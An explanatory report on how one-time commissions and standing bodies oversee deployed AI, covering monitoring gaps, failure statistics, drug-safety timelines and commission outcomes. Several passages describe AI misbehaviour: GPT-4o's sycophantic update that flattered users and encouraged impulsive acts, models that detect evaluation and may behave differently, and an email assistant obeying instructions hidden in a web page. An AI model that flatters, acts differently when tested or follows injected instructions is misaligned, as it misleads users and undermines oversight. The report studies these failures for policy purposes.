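# Standing Oversight Bodies and One-Time Commissions for Deployed AI

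## Commissions, standing bodies and failures that appear after release

Governments oversee risky technologies through two broad kinds of public body. A one-time commission studies a question or an event, reports and closes. A standing body has no planned end and keeps monitoring, investigating or regulating for as long as the law and its budget allow. Glassman (2015), in *Congressional Membership and Appointment Authority to Advisory Commissions, Boards, and Groups*, similarly divides the bodies that the US Congress creates into temporary ones with a single task and permanent ones with a continuing purpose.

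The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) that people already use, because developers' tests before release miss some failures that appear only in real use. These are called deployment-only failures. Somebody has to notice such a failure, find its cause and get it fixed, and a body that has already closed cannot do so.

### One-time commissions

US law does not define a congressional commission, so the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines one as a temporary, independent body with several members that Congress establishes to advise or commemorate. Members of Congress appoint at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025. Some only organised anniversaries, while the rest either studied a policy problem or investigated an event.

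A study commission examines a subject and asks what the government should do about it. The main American example for AI is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018. Its *Final Report* describes its task as recommending ways to advance AI for national security and defence. The commission produced five reports in three years and was due to dissolve on 1 October 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*.

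An inquiry into an event begins after something has gone wrong. One example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had 80 full-time paid staff. In Britain, a public inquiry usually does this work. A minister sets it up, chooses the chair and fixes the terms of reference, the written questions it must answer. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* reports that judges or former judges have chaired 64% of the inquiries launched since 1990. An inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel testimony and documents, but it cannot decide criminal or civil liability.

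American commissions usually have weaker powers. They can make recommendations but cannot carry them out. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022) found only 12 commissions since 1989 that could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence. Many more can request information from federal agencies but typically cannot enforce these requests. This limits inquiries into AI, because private companies hold most of the relevant records.

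Commissions' budgets and lifetimes vary widely. Congressional commissions cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, and most pay their members only expenses. Congress has given some less than six months to report and others three years or more. Straus notes that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can alone take six months. Completed British inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average, ranging from 45 days to more than 13 years. A commission's end date is often tied to its report. The Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, for instance, had to close 60 days after submitting its report.

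### Standing bodies and advisory panels

Regulators and investigation boards are the two main kinds of standing body. A regulator can set legally binding rules for an industry and can usually punish those who break them. Many regulators also carry out post-market surveillance, the systematic collection and analysis of data on a product after it goes on sale. An investigation board establishes why accidents happened and recommends changes, without assigning legal fault. The best-known example, the US National Transportation Safety Board, can demand evidence, but other agencies and companies decide whether to adopt its recommendations.

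Advisory panels are harder to classify as standing bodies or one-time commissions. They bring together outside experts and affected groups to advise an agency or the president, often for many years, but most panels in the United States have a formal expiry date. One such panel is the National AI Advisory Committee, which receives management support from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its subjects include competitiveness, the AI workforce, accountability and legal rights.

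| Body | Mandate | Members | Powers | Budget | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study commission | A policy question | Experts, officials, sometimes legislators | Recommends; rarely has subpoenas | One-off | In its statute, often soon after the final report |
| Inquiry into an event | What happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat | A chair, often a judge, or a panel | Recommends; often compels evidence | One-off, sometimes very large | When its work is complete |
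| Advisory panel | Continuing advice | Outside experts and affected groups | Recommends | Usually from the host agency | Two years by default in the US, renewable |
| Investigation board | Causes of accidents in its field | Appointed members with permanent investigators | Compels evidence; recommends | Recurring | None planned |
| Regulator | Conduct or products of an industry | Appointed heads with permanent staff | Makes or enforces binding rules | Recurring, from taxes, industry fees or both | None planned |

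The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets the expiry date. Under section 1013 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an advisory committee ends no later than two years after its creation, with two exceptions. If the president or a federal official created the committee, either may renew it before the deadline, for two years at a time. If Congress created it, Congress may set a different lifetime in the law. In both cases, the committee must file a new charter, which states its mission and duties, every two years, and it may not act until it has done so.

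Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024) counted 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58% of them, so the two-year default is far from universal. Where Congress has waived it, only new legislation can end the committee. Renewal can also keep a committee going for decades. President Reagan's order creating the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee set it to end on 31 December 1982 unless extended. The executive order of 29 September 2025, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), continues it to 30 September 2027. Administrations can also end committees early. NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 of them.

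### Why some failures appear only after release

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that nobody can reliably anticipate many of AI's harms before a model is available for use. A careful test can miss a failure for at least five reasons.

Some failures are too rare for testing to catch reliably. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine once in a million answers, a test of several thousand questions will almost certainly miss the error, but it will soon occur once the product has millions of users. AI systems can also give different answers to the same question, so a system may later fail on a question it answered well in testing.

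People also use systems in ways that the testers never considered. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A tester checking only whether the chatbot wrote fluent legal prose would not have found this problem.

Interaction with other systems is a third source of failures after release. Stein and Dunlop point out that a model's performance may change when someone connects it to a tool such as a web browser, and nobody can test every interaction between two AI systems. For example, an email assistant that is harmless alone may forward private messages once it has a browser, because it follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Unintended connections matter too, as in the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

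Developers also change models after release, so the version people are using may not be the one that passed the test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. Users change too, as they learn new habits and their questions become less like the ones in the test.

The last source is slow harm to many people. Stein and Dunlop mention recruiters who rely on GPT-4 to screen job applications and may reject people because of their names. Each applicant sees one rejection, which looks ordinary. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions, and until then there may be no incident to report.

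A single failure can have several of these sources, but it is useful to separate them because each calls for different evidence. Detecting rare events requires a large volume of use and a way for people to report what they saw. Detecting changes after release requires repeated testing of the same system, and detecting slow harm requires records that cover whole groups of people.

### What NIST found about monitoring

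The fullest official survey of this problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It describes what practitioners monitor after release and what stops them from doing it well. The team at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 attendees. The team also reviewed literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers into the same six categories.

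| Category | What monitoring measures | A gap or barrier in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Detecting gradual decline; too few reliable answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Little research on how people and AI influence each other |
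| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and other rules | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Incident records that miss harm spread over many people |

In the security entry, Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which suggests that they may behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, even a test that covers the relevant situation can give a misleading result.

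Other problems affect all six categories. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring, and the channels for sharing what they learn are immature. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Some attendees did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and others saw little incentive to report at all. One complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which would favour dramatic failures over slow ones. The developer, the company hosting the model and the business using it each see only part of what happens. For models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public, there may be no central party monitoring them, and nobody can recall the copies.

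Cost and speed make this worse. Vendors add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them, use grows too quickly for human reviewers to keep up, and qualified staff are hard to hire. Attendees also described outside evaluations as "often one-off events" and asked how to build something lasting.

The report is limited as evidence because it collects what practitioners said and researchers wrote, without testing any monitoring method or counting how many failures existing methods miss. The workshop quotations come from notes, since nobody recorded the sessions. The report does establish that people close to the work see similar gaps, and that many of these concern institutions as much as technique, as when one attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

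### From a failure to a working repair

One way to judge any oversight body, temporary or permanent, is by how well it handles each of the four steps between a failure and a lasting repair. A body may be good at one step and useless at the next.

The first step is to detect the failure, and the useful measure is detection lag, the time between a failure first occurring and someone able to act learning of it. The earliest evidence may be a signal (a pattern in the data that suggests a product is causing harm) or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). A newspaper or a victim may detect a failure before any official does, so it matters who found it as well as when.

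Next the body has to investigate the failure and establish its cause firmly enough for someone to choose a remedy. With AI, investigators may need the exact version of the model, the logs of what it did and an account of how the customer had set it up. Legal power to demand this material helps only if the company has kept it and the investigators have the skill to interpret it.

The third step is to get a correction made. A regulator may order one, but a commission or an investigation board has to persuade someone else to make it. Publishing a recommendation does not complete this step. The Institute for Government counts 3,175 recommendations from 54 British inquiries between 1990 and 2024, but the count does not show how many were followed.

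Finally, someone has to examine the system again in real use to check that the correction worked. The fault may have survived the repair, or the repair may have caused a new one, and a later update to an AI system can undo a good fix. The body that investigated need not do this check itself. Before a commission closes, it can ask an agency or an auditor to do it, provided that one exists with the necessary authority and money.

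## How much use and how much time it takes for a failure to show

How soon a failure shows after release depends on how often it occurs and how heavily people use the system. Simple arithmetic with these two quantities gives an estimate of how much a test before release can rule out and how long an oversight body may have to keep watching.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability, p, each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it passes a single test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures in n tests, they conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.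 The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, while 100 million uses a day will produce about 1,000 failures a day. Testers would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the public reaches that many uses in just over four minutes.

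Faults take much longer to show in products with few users. If doctors at one hospital use a tool 200 times a day and it has the same failure rate, it will fail once every 500 days on average. There is a 69% chance that it will not fail in the first six months. Fifty such hospitals would together see a failure about every ten days, but only someone who collected all their records would know that.

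### What testers choose to test

The rule of three works only if the tests resemble real use. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 very long conversations, and these make up 1% of its use, the overall failure rate is again 1 in 100,000. But even a million single-question tests will never find the problem. Near-copies also add little, since 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, may cover little more than 100 situations.

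A tester who suspects that long conversations are the weak point can find failures far more easily by testing only those. In 10,000 long conversations, the tester should expect about ten failures and will almost certainly see at least one. This is adversarial testing, in which testers look for the inputs most likely to make a system fail. The results do not give the failure rate in ordinary use unless the testers also know how common those inputs are.

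OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests of the company's models on more than 1,000 mental-health conversations that it had selected for their difficulty. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI cautions that error rates in these tests do not represent average use.

Researchers have also tried to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a particular bad behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, so they extended the trend to much larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, such as from 10,000 test queries to 10 million. However, a system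 with 100 million uses a day would pass 10 million in under two and a half hours.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a related method on 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing 309 originals 25 times each. Estimates from 30% of the queries reliably approximated the risk in the other 70%. But both groups came from the same pool, so the result does not show how well the method would work when users start asking for something new. Such forecasts also require someone to decide in advance which behaviour to look for.

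### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made no such check for flattery before it released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the tests the update did go through. OpenAI used standard sets of questions to measure its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results "generally looked good". Safety tests focused on the direct harm a malicious user could do. In a small trial with real users (an A/B test), people seemed to like the new version.

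Some of OpenAI's own expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, in their hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the release process. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable figures and launched the update.

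The cause was probably a combination of changes to the training. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on users' ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, and a larger trial might only have collected more favorable ratings.

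OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

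The episode of sycophancy that followed an update to GPT‑4o lasted about five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of it, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could act so quickly because the behaviour was easy to notice in ordinary conversations, and the company ran the model on its own computers and still had the earlier version. These are OpenAI's own accounts of its mistake, and they include no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

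No commission could have formed in five days, and a regulator would probably also have been too slow unless it had access to the company's data. An outside body could be more useful afterwards. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. Checking whether it keeps those promises takes years, and someone has to repeat the check each time the model changes.

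### Small percentages of a very large public

The flattery was easy to notice because so many users encountered it. Other problems appear in a tiny share of conversations but still affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of its weekly users showed signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It did not say how many users it had in total, but Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites a figure of 800 million a week from OpenAI's chief executive. The technology news site The Decoder multiplied OpenAI's percentages by that total to get the numbers of people in the last column.

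| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These figures show how many chances the chatbot has to respond badly. If it mishandled the conversations of 1 in 100 of the people with signs of suicidal planning, it would fail 12,000 people a week. The figures do not count the chatbot's failures or show that it caused anyone's distress. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some appear in more than one row.

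Counting rare events accurately is hard, even with access to every conversation. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, it will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad response. Clinicians who rated the models' answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

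The greater obstacle for an outside investigator is access to the conversations. A psychiatrist may see one patient whose delusions grew during months of talking with a chatbot, but cannot tell from that case whether the chatbot made them worse or how often this happens. OpenAI holds the conversations, and it published these estimates nearly three years after releasing ChatGPT. It also warned that its methods are still developing and that later figures may not be comparable, so a single report based on these estimates would give little idea of whether the problem was growing. Someone would have to apply the same definitions year after year to find out.

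### How long problems with medicines take to emerge

Medicines provide better evidence on these delays, because drug regulators record when they approve a product and when they later act on a safety problem. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of treatments for acute injuries, about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 needed significant safety action after they went on sale. The review also cites a study in which half of all new boxed warnings, the most prominent warnings on American drug labels, came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

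*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examines the 52 new cancer drugs to which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Accelerated approval lets a drug reach patients sooner, on early evidence of benefit. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of the drugs, or 69%. Most of these actions were new warnings and precautions, but two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years, and the middle half of the cases fell between 1.3 and 3.8 years.

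A simple model turns these medians into the share of problems that a body would see in a given time. It covers only drugs that will eventually have a safety action. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a drug with no safety action so far has the same chance of its first one in the next month, however long it has been on sale. If half the drugs have had their first action by time m, the share that have had it by time t is 1 − 2^(−t/m). For boxed warnings, the model assumes that m is seven years.

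| Time since release | Any safety action on the cancer drugs (median 2.2 years) | Boxed warnings (median 7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15% | 5% |
| 18 months | 38% | 14% |
| 10 years | 96% | 63% |

The cancer-drug data suggest that the early figures are too high. If the hazard were constant, a quarter of the first actions would have come within 11 months, but that took about 16 months. A curve that lets the hazard rise over time, fitted to the middle half of the cases, puts about 7% of first actions within six months and 30% within 18 months. Even these figures may be too high, because drugs approved near the end of the period had less time for late problems to emerge.

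An 18-month commission that began work on the day of a product's release would thus miss most of the safety problems in both groups of drugs. It would probably have less than 18 months to observe, because setting up a commission can take six months, as Straus noted. A commission that studies older products has an advantage because it starts with the problems already found.

These percentages do not transfer directly to AI. A chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas a new cancer drug may take years to reach a few thousand, so common failures should appear much sooner in AI. The failure in the GPT-4o update took days to appear. But the drug figures come from a system that requires companies to report suspected harms to the regulator. With weaker reporting, an equally serious problem could take longer to reach anyone with the power to act.

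A drug also stays the same compound while it is on sale, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each update partly restarted the period of observation. The share of AI systems that will eventually need a safety correction is also unknown, whereas for the cancer drugs it was 69%. The drug evidence supports the more limited conclusion that some serious problems take years to emerge, even when a regulator is looking for them.

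### How far AI moves during a commission

While a commission works, developers also release more capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this progress with a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The model itself is often several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

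Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times during an 18-month commission, a 32-fold increase. It would grow about threefold in six months, the length of one proposed AI commission. METR (2026) gives a slower rate for its original data, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the horizon would grow about sixfold over 18 months.

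METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Small changes in the doubling time still compound, so a 10% change in either direction from 3.6 months would put growth over 18 months anywhere between 23-fold and 47-fold.

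However, a task that is 32 times as long is not 32 times as difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

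Progress in everyday work may also be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI's figure widened between June and October 2026. Naam used estimates derived from other benchmark scores, so the comparison does not directly test METR's own measurements. It is still a good reason not to treat 32-fold as the growth in what people can safely hand over to AI.

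Time horizons are also a poor guide to rare failures. METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, but not for 99%, partly because that would require many more tasks. Such a test has far too few tasks to detect a serious error that occurs in 1 task out of 100,000. Serious errors can be more common in longer tasks, because the system has more opportunities to make them. If each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error that nobody corrects, about 10% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks will contain at least one.

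A commission that closes after six months will miss many problems that emerge late. One that works for three years will see more of them, but much of its evidence will concern models that developers have since replaced. A commission can reduce this difficulty by reporting in stages, as the NSCAI did, but the updates stop when it closes.

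## How a one-time commission works and what becomes of its findings

When a commission closes, its findings pass to people who may have had no part in the work and may not welcome them. Governments have reorganised whole departments on a commission's advice and have also shelved reports whose warnings later came true. What happens to the findings depends on how the commissioners prepared, events outside their control and whether anyone keeps checking on them afterwards.

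### From mandate to closure

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to devise a strategy against cyberattacks. *Recipe for Success* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), follows the commission from start to finish, using interviews with its members and staff. The account is friendly, since the commission's former executive director now runs a follow-up project at FDD, a research institute in Washington.

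A commission starts with a mandate. The political scientist Jordan Tama writes in Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed* that a very broad mandate can leave members without a focus, while a narrow one may confine them to a single agency's mistakes and keep them from examining the root causes.

The next step is to appoint members and hire staff. The Solarium commission had 14 members: four legislators, four executive branch officials and six people from outside government. Mark Montgomery, its executive director, told FDD that "a shocking number of commissions" spend 12 to 18 months on what should be the first two months of work, which could use up most of the time a commission has if it must report in 18 months. Finding a chair can be just as slow. Britain's inquiry into child sexual abuse lost its first two chairs within months, after victims objected to their links with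 former politicians, and a later chair resigned in 2016.

The members and staff then gather evidence. The Solarium staff conducted more than 300 interviews, and Montgomery estimated that 30% of the recommendations came from talking to industry and other outsiders. The commission depended on these outsiders' cooperation. An inquiry without legal powers may discover too late that it needs them. This happened to the British inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon software, which the government had to convert into a statutory inquiry. The Institute for Government found that such conversions delay proceedings.

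The Solarium commission went further than most by having its staff turn 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Two of the legislators on the commission also sat on the armed services committees, which write an annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. Nine months after the report came out in March 2020, that bill contained 22 of the commission's provisions. The commission was also lucky, because the pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying and legislators needed ready-to-use material.

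When a commission closes, its staff return to their old employers or find new ones, and any legal power to demand documents lapses. A company that had shown the commission its records would have no duty to show anyone the next month's. Much of the staff's practical knowledge is also lost. Under British guidance, the secretary of each inquiry should write a paper on the lessons for future inquiries. At least 25 inquiries have finished since the guidance came in, but the Institute for Government found that very few had produced such a paper. Chairs and secretaries told the institute that they felt they were starting from scratch.

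### What a temporary body gains

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama argues that the many people in Washington who regard commissions as a way to bury a problem underestimate them. He attributes a commission's influence mainly to its political credibility, and much less to its technical expertise. Its members are eminent, independent and usually drawn from both parties, so when they agree, legislators can support their proposals at less political risk.

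*Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) reports that more than two-thirds of the commissions Tama had studied issued unanimous final reports. Members near the end of their careers find it easier to agree. James Baker, a former secretary of state who co-chaired a commission on the Iraq war, told Tama that "has-beens" are useful because "they have no political ax to grind". Commissioners also spend dozens of hours together in private, which members of congressional committees rarely do.

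Commissioners can also propose changes that an agency would never propose for itself. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission on the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons, largely to relieve political pressure before an election. Its 74 proposals included combining three FBI divisions into a national security service, which the FBI's director opposed. Bush told agency heads to report their plans to his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, who met them frequently and pressed them to act. The FBI had a national security branch within a year. A senior FBI official later told Tama that this happened because the commission prompted Bush to insist on it. It mattered both that outsiders made the proposal and that somebody with authority stayed to enforce it.

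Public attention does not reliably turn a commission's findings into policy. The report of President Johnson's commission on the urban riots of 1967 sold more than two million copies, yet Tama found that it produced no significant policy change. Another commission, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned in January 2001 that terrorists would probably attack on American soil. The press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up its main proposal, and in 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which brought together 22 organisations and about 180,000 employees. A report can therefore be useful long after its commission has disbanded, though this one drew little attention until the attacks.

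### How often governments adopt the recommendations

Tama's book tests these ideas on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and the end of 2006. Tama counted only advisory panels that included at least one private citizen and had to report within four years. He separated crisis commissions, which follow a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which are created in calmer times to advance a policy.

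He measured influence in two ways. The first was whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. The second was a rating from 1 (no impact) to 5 (very large impact), based on his interviews with 209 commissioners, staff and officials. The median rating was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission received the highest rating, 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces received the lowest, 1.33. He also used statistical tests to separate the effects of different factors, and examined eight commissions on terrorism in detail.

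Crisis commissions did best at getting their recommendations adopted, especially those with a narrow mandate and those created by the executive branch. According to FDD, commissions with all these advantages see about half of their recommendations adopted, compared with about 31% for commissions formed without a crisis. Tama writes in Just Security that about half of the most important recommendations succeed when a report is unanimous, and about a third when members dissent. Executive branch commissions do better partly because they finish sooner, when public pressure for reform has had less time to fade. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created, took about a year and a half. An independent investigation of the 2012 attack on the US mission in Benghazi took three months, as Tama notes in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*.

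These figures do not show how much of the reform the commissions caused. After a disaster, legislators may be ready to change the law even without a commission, and commission members may agree more easily on an uncontroversial subject. Tama's statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it with only 51 cases. His case studies help more, since he could ask officials whether a reform would have happened anyway.

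Four scholars discuss the study in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012). Loch Johnson, who had worked for a commission on intelligence in the 1990s, objected to the ratings. That commission received 2.78, while a commission on terrorism received 3.08 even though the government had adopted none of its principal recommendations a year and a half later. Johnson thought the intelligence commission had led to many useful changes inside the agencies. Some ratings were also based on only two interviews, and the median was six.

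Tama's measure of success is also open to objection. Tama counted adoption because a commission has usually disbanded long before anyone carries out its proposals. Amy Zegart, who required implementation, found that the government had not carried out most proposals of intelligence commissions in the decade before September 2001. The two also studied different years, but the choice of measure clearly matters. For example, Congress adopted the 9/11 Commission's proposal for a director of national intelligence but gave the director much less authority than the commission had wanted.

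If the pattern holds for AI, a commission formed after a spectacular accident has a fair chance of being heard. But slow harms, such as biased screening of job applicants, may never produce the sudden pressure that helped the crisis commissions Tama studied.

### What British governments did after inquiries

Britain has better evidence on what happens after an inquiry reports. According to the Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, only six of the 68 public inquiries held between 1990 and 2017 later received dedicated scrutiny from a select committee, a group of legislators that examines the government's work. The best example followed the inquiry into deaths and poor care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. The health committee held its own investigation, and the health department published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine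 months later.

Without such scrutiny, it may be unclear even how many recommendations were carried out. Kate Eves led an inquiry into abuse at Brook House, an immigration detention centre near Gatwick Airport. A year after the inquiry ended, she said the government had implemented one of her 33 recommendations, according to *Public inquiries: are they fit for purpose?* (Williams, 2026). The BBC could not establish whether the government had accepted another 23 and found no information about five more.

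The largest count comes from the Thirlwall Inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester. Its staff examined 29 earlier inquiries and found that only 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations had been adopted, or about one in five. A government may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, but some failures to act seem to have led to deaths. The Institute for Government cites a House of Lords finding that the fire at Grenfell Tower, which killed 72 people in 2017, might have been prevented if the authorities had acted on an inquest into an earlier fire at Lakanal House. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry into the 2017 bombing of Manchester Arena, found that failings identified after the London bombings of 2005 had recurred.

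In September 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed, as its main recommendation, a new parliamentary body to track inquiry recommendations and hold the government to account for them, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024). The committee complained, in a passage quoted by the Local Government Lawyer, that there was "no systematic means of monitoring implementation", even for recommendations the government had accepted. 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* explains that the committee considered and rejected the independent monitors used in Australia, who sometimes inspect sites in person. Rejecting them was a real loss, because an inspector can see whether a change works, which legislators can't learn just by asking a minister whether it has been made.

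The government replied in February 2025. It accepted six of the committee's nine recommendations, according to the London barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025). It treated the recommendations on monitoring as a matter "for Parliament", a phrase that peers criticised in a House of Lords debate that April. In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, the UK government promised only to examine how to make the handling of recommendations more transparent. It has since set up a web page for tracking recommendations. In December 2025 the Institute for Government found that the page had progress dashboards for only four inquiries and, for the rest, linked to the reports.

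### Three commissions on technology

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had most of the advantages of a temporary body. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and the 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They understood the technology and owed little to any government agency. But some of their companies stood to gain from the public AI spending they recommended. A privacy group had to sue to open the commission's records and meetings to the public.

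The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 14 months after the commission closed. The commissioners had warned about several dangers of AI, including its use in disinformation, but they could not study how hundreds of millions of people would use a chatbot. Congress had set both their subject and their closing date. Schmidt and some of the staff continued the work through a private non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which could publish and lobby but did not have the commission's legal standing.

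New York City's task force on automated decision systems failed earlier, while it was still gathering evidence. City agencies were using software to help with decisions such as assigning pupils to schools. The original bill, introduced in 2017, would have made agencies publish the source code of such systems. The City Council instead passed a law creating the task force to recommend how the city should oversee them. The law gave the task force no power to compel disclosure and protected confidential business information.

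The mayor appointed officials, academics and advocates to the task force in May 2018. Some members asked for a list of the systems the city used so they could base their advice on real examples. City officials resisted, citing practical and security concerns, and argued that the task force had been asked to recommend general procedures, not review particular systems. In April 2019, two academic members, Solon Barocas and Julia Stoyanovich, told the council that the city had still not given them the information they needed.

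The task force's report, published in November 2019, consisted mostly of broad principles. Critics led by the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, published a "shadow report" the next month with more specific proposals. The task force could not tell residents which systems were making errors or whom they affected, because it never had the means to find out. A permanent body with the same powers would also have been refused access, and more time would have helped only if it had changed that.

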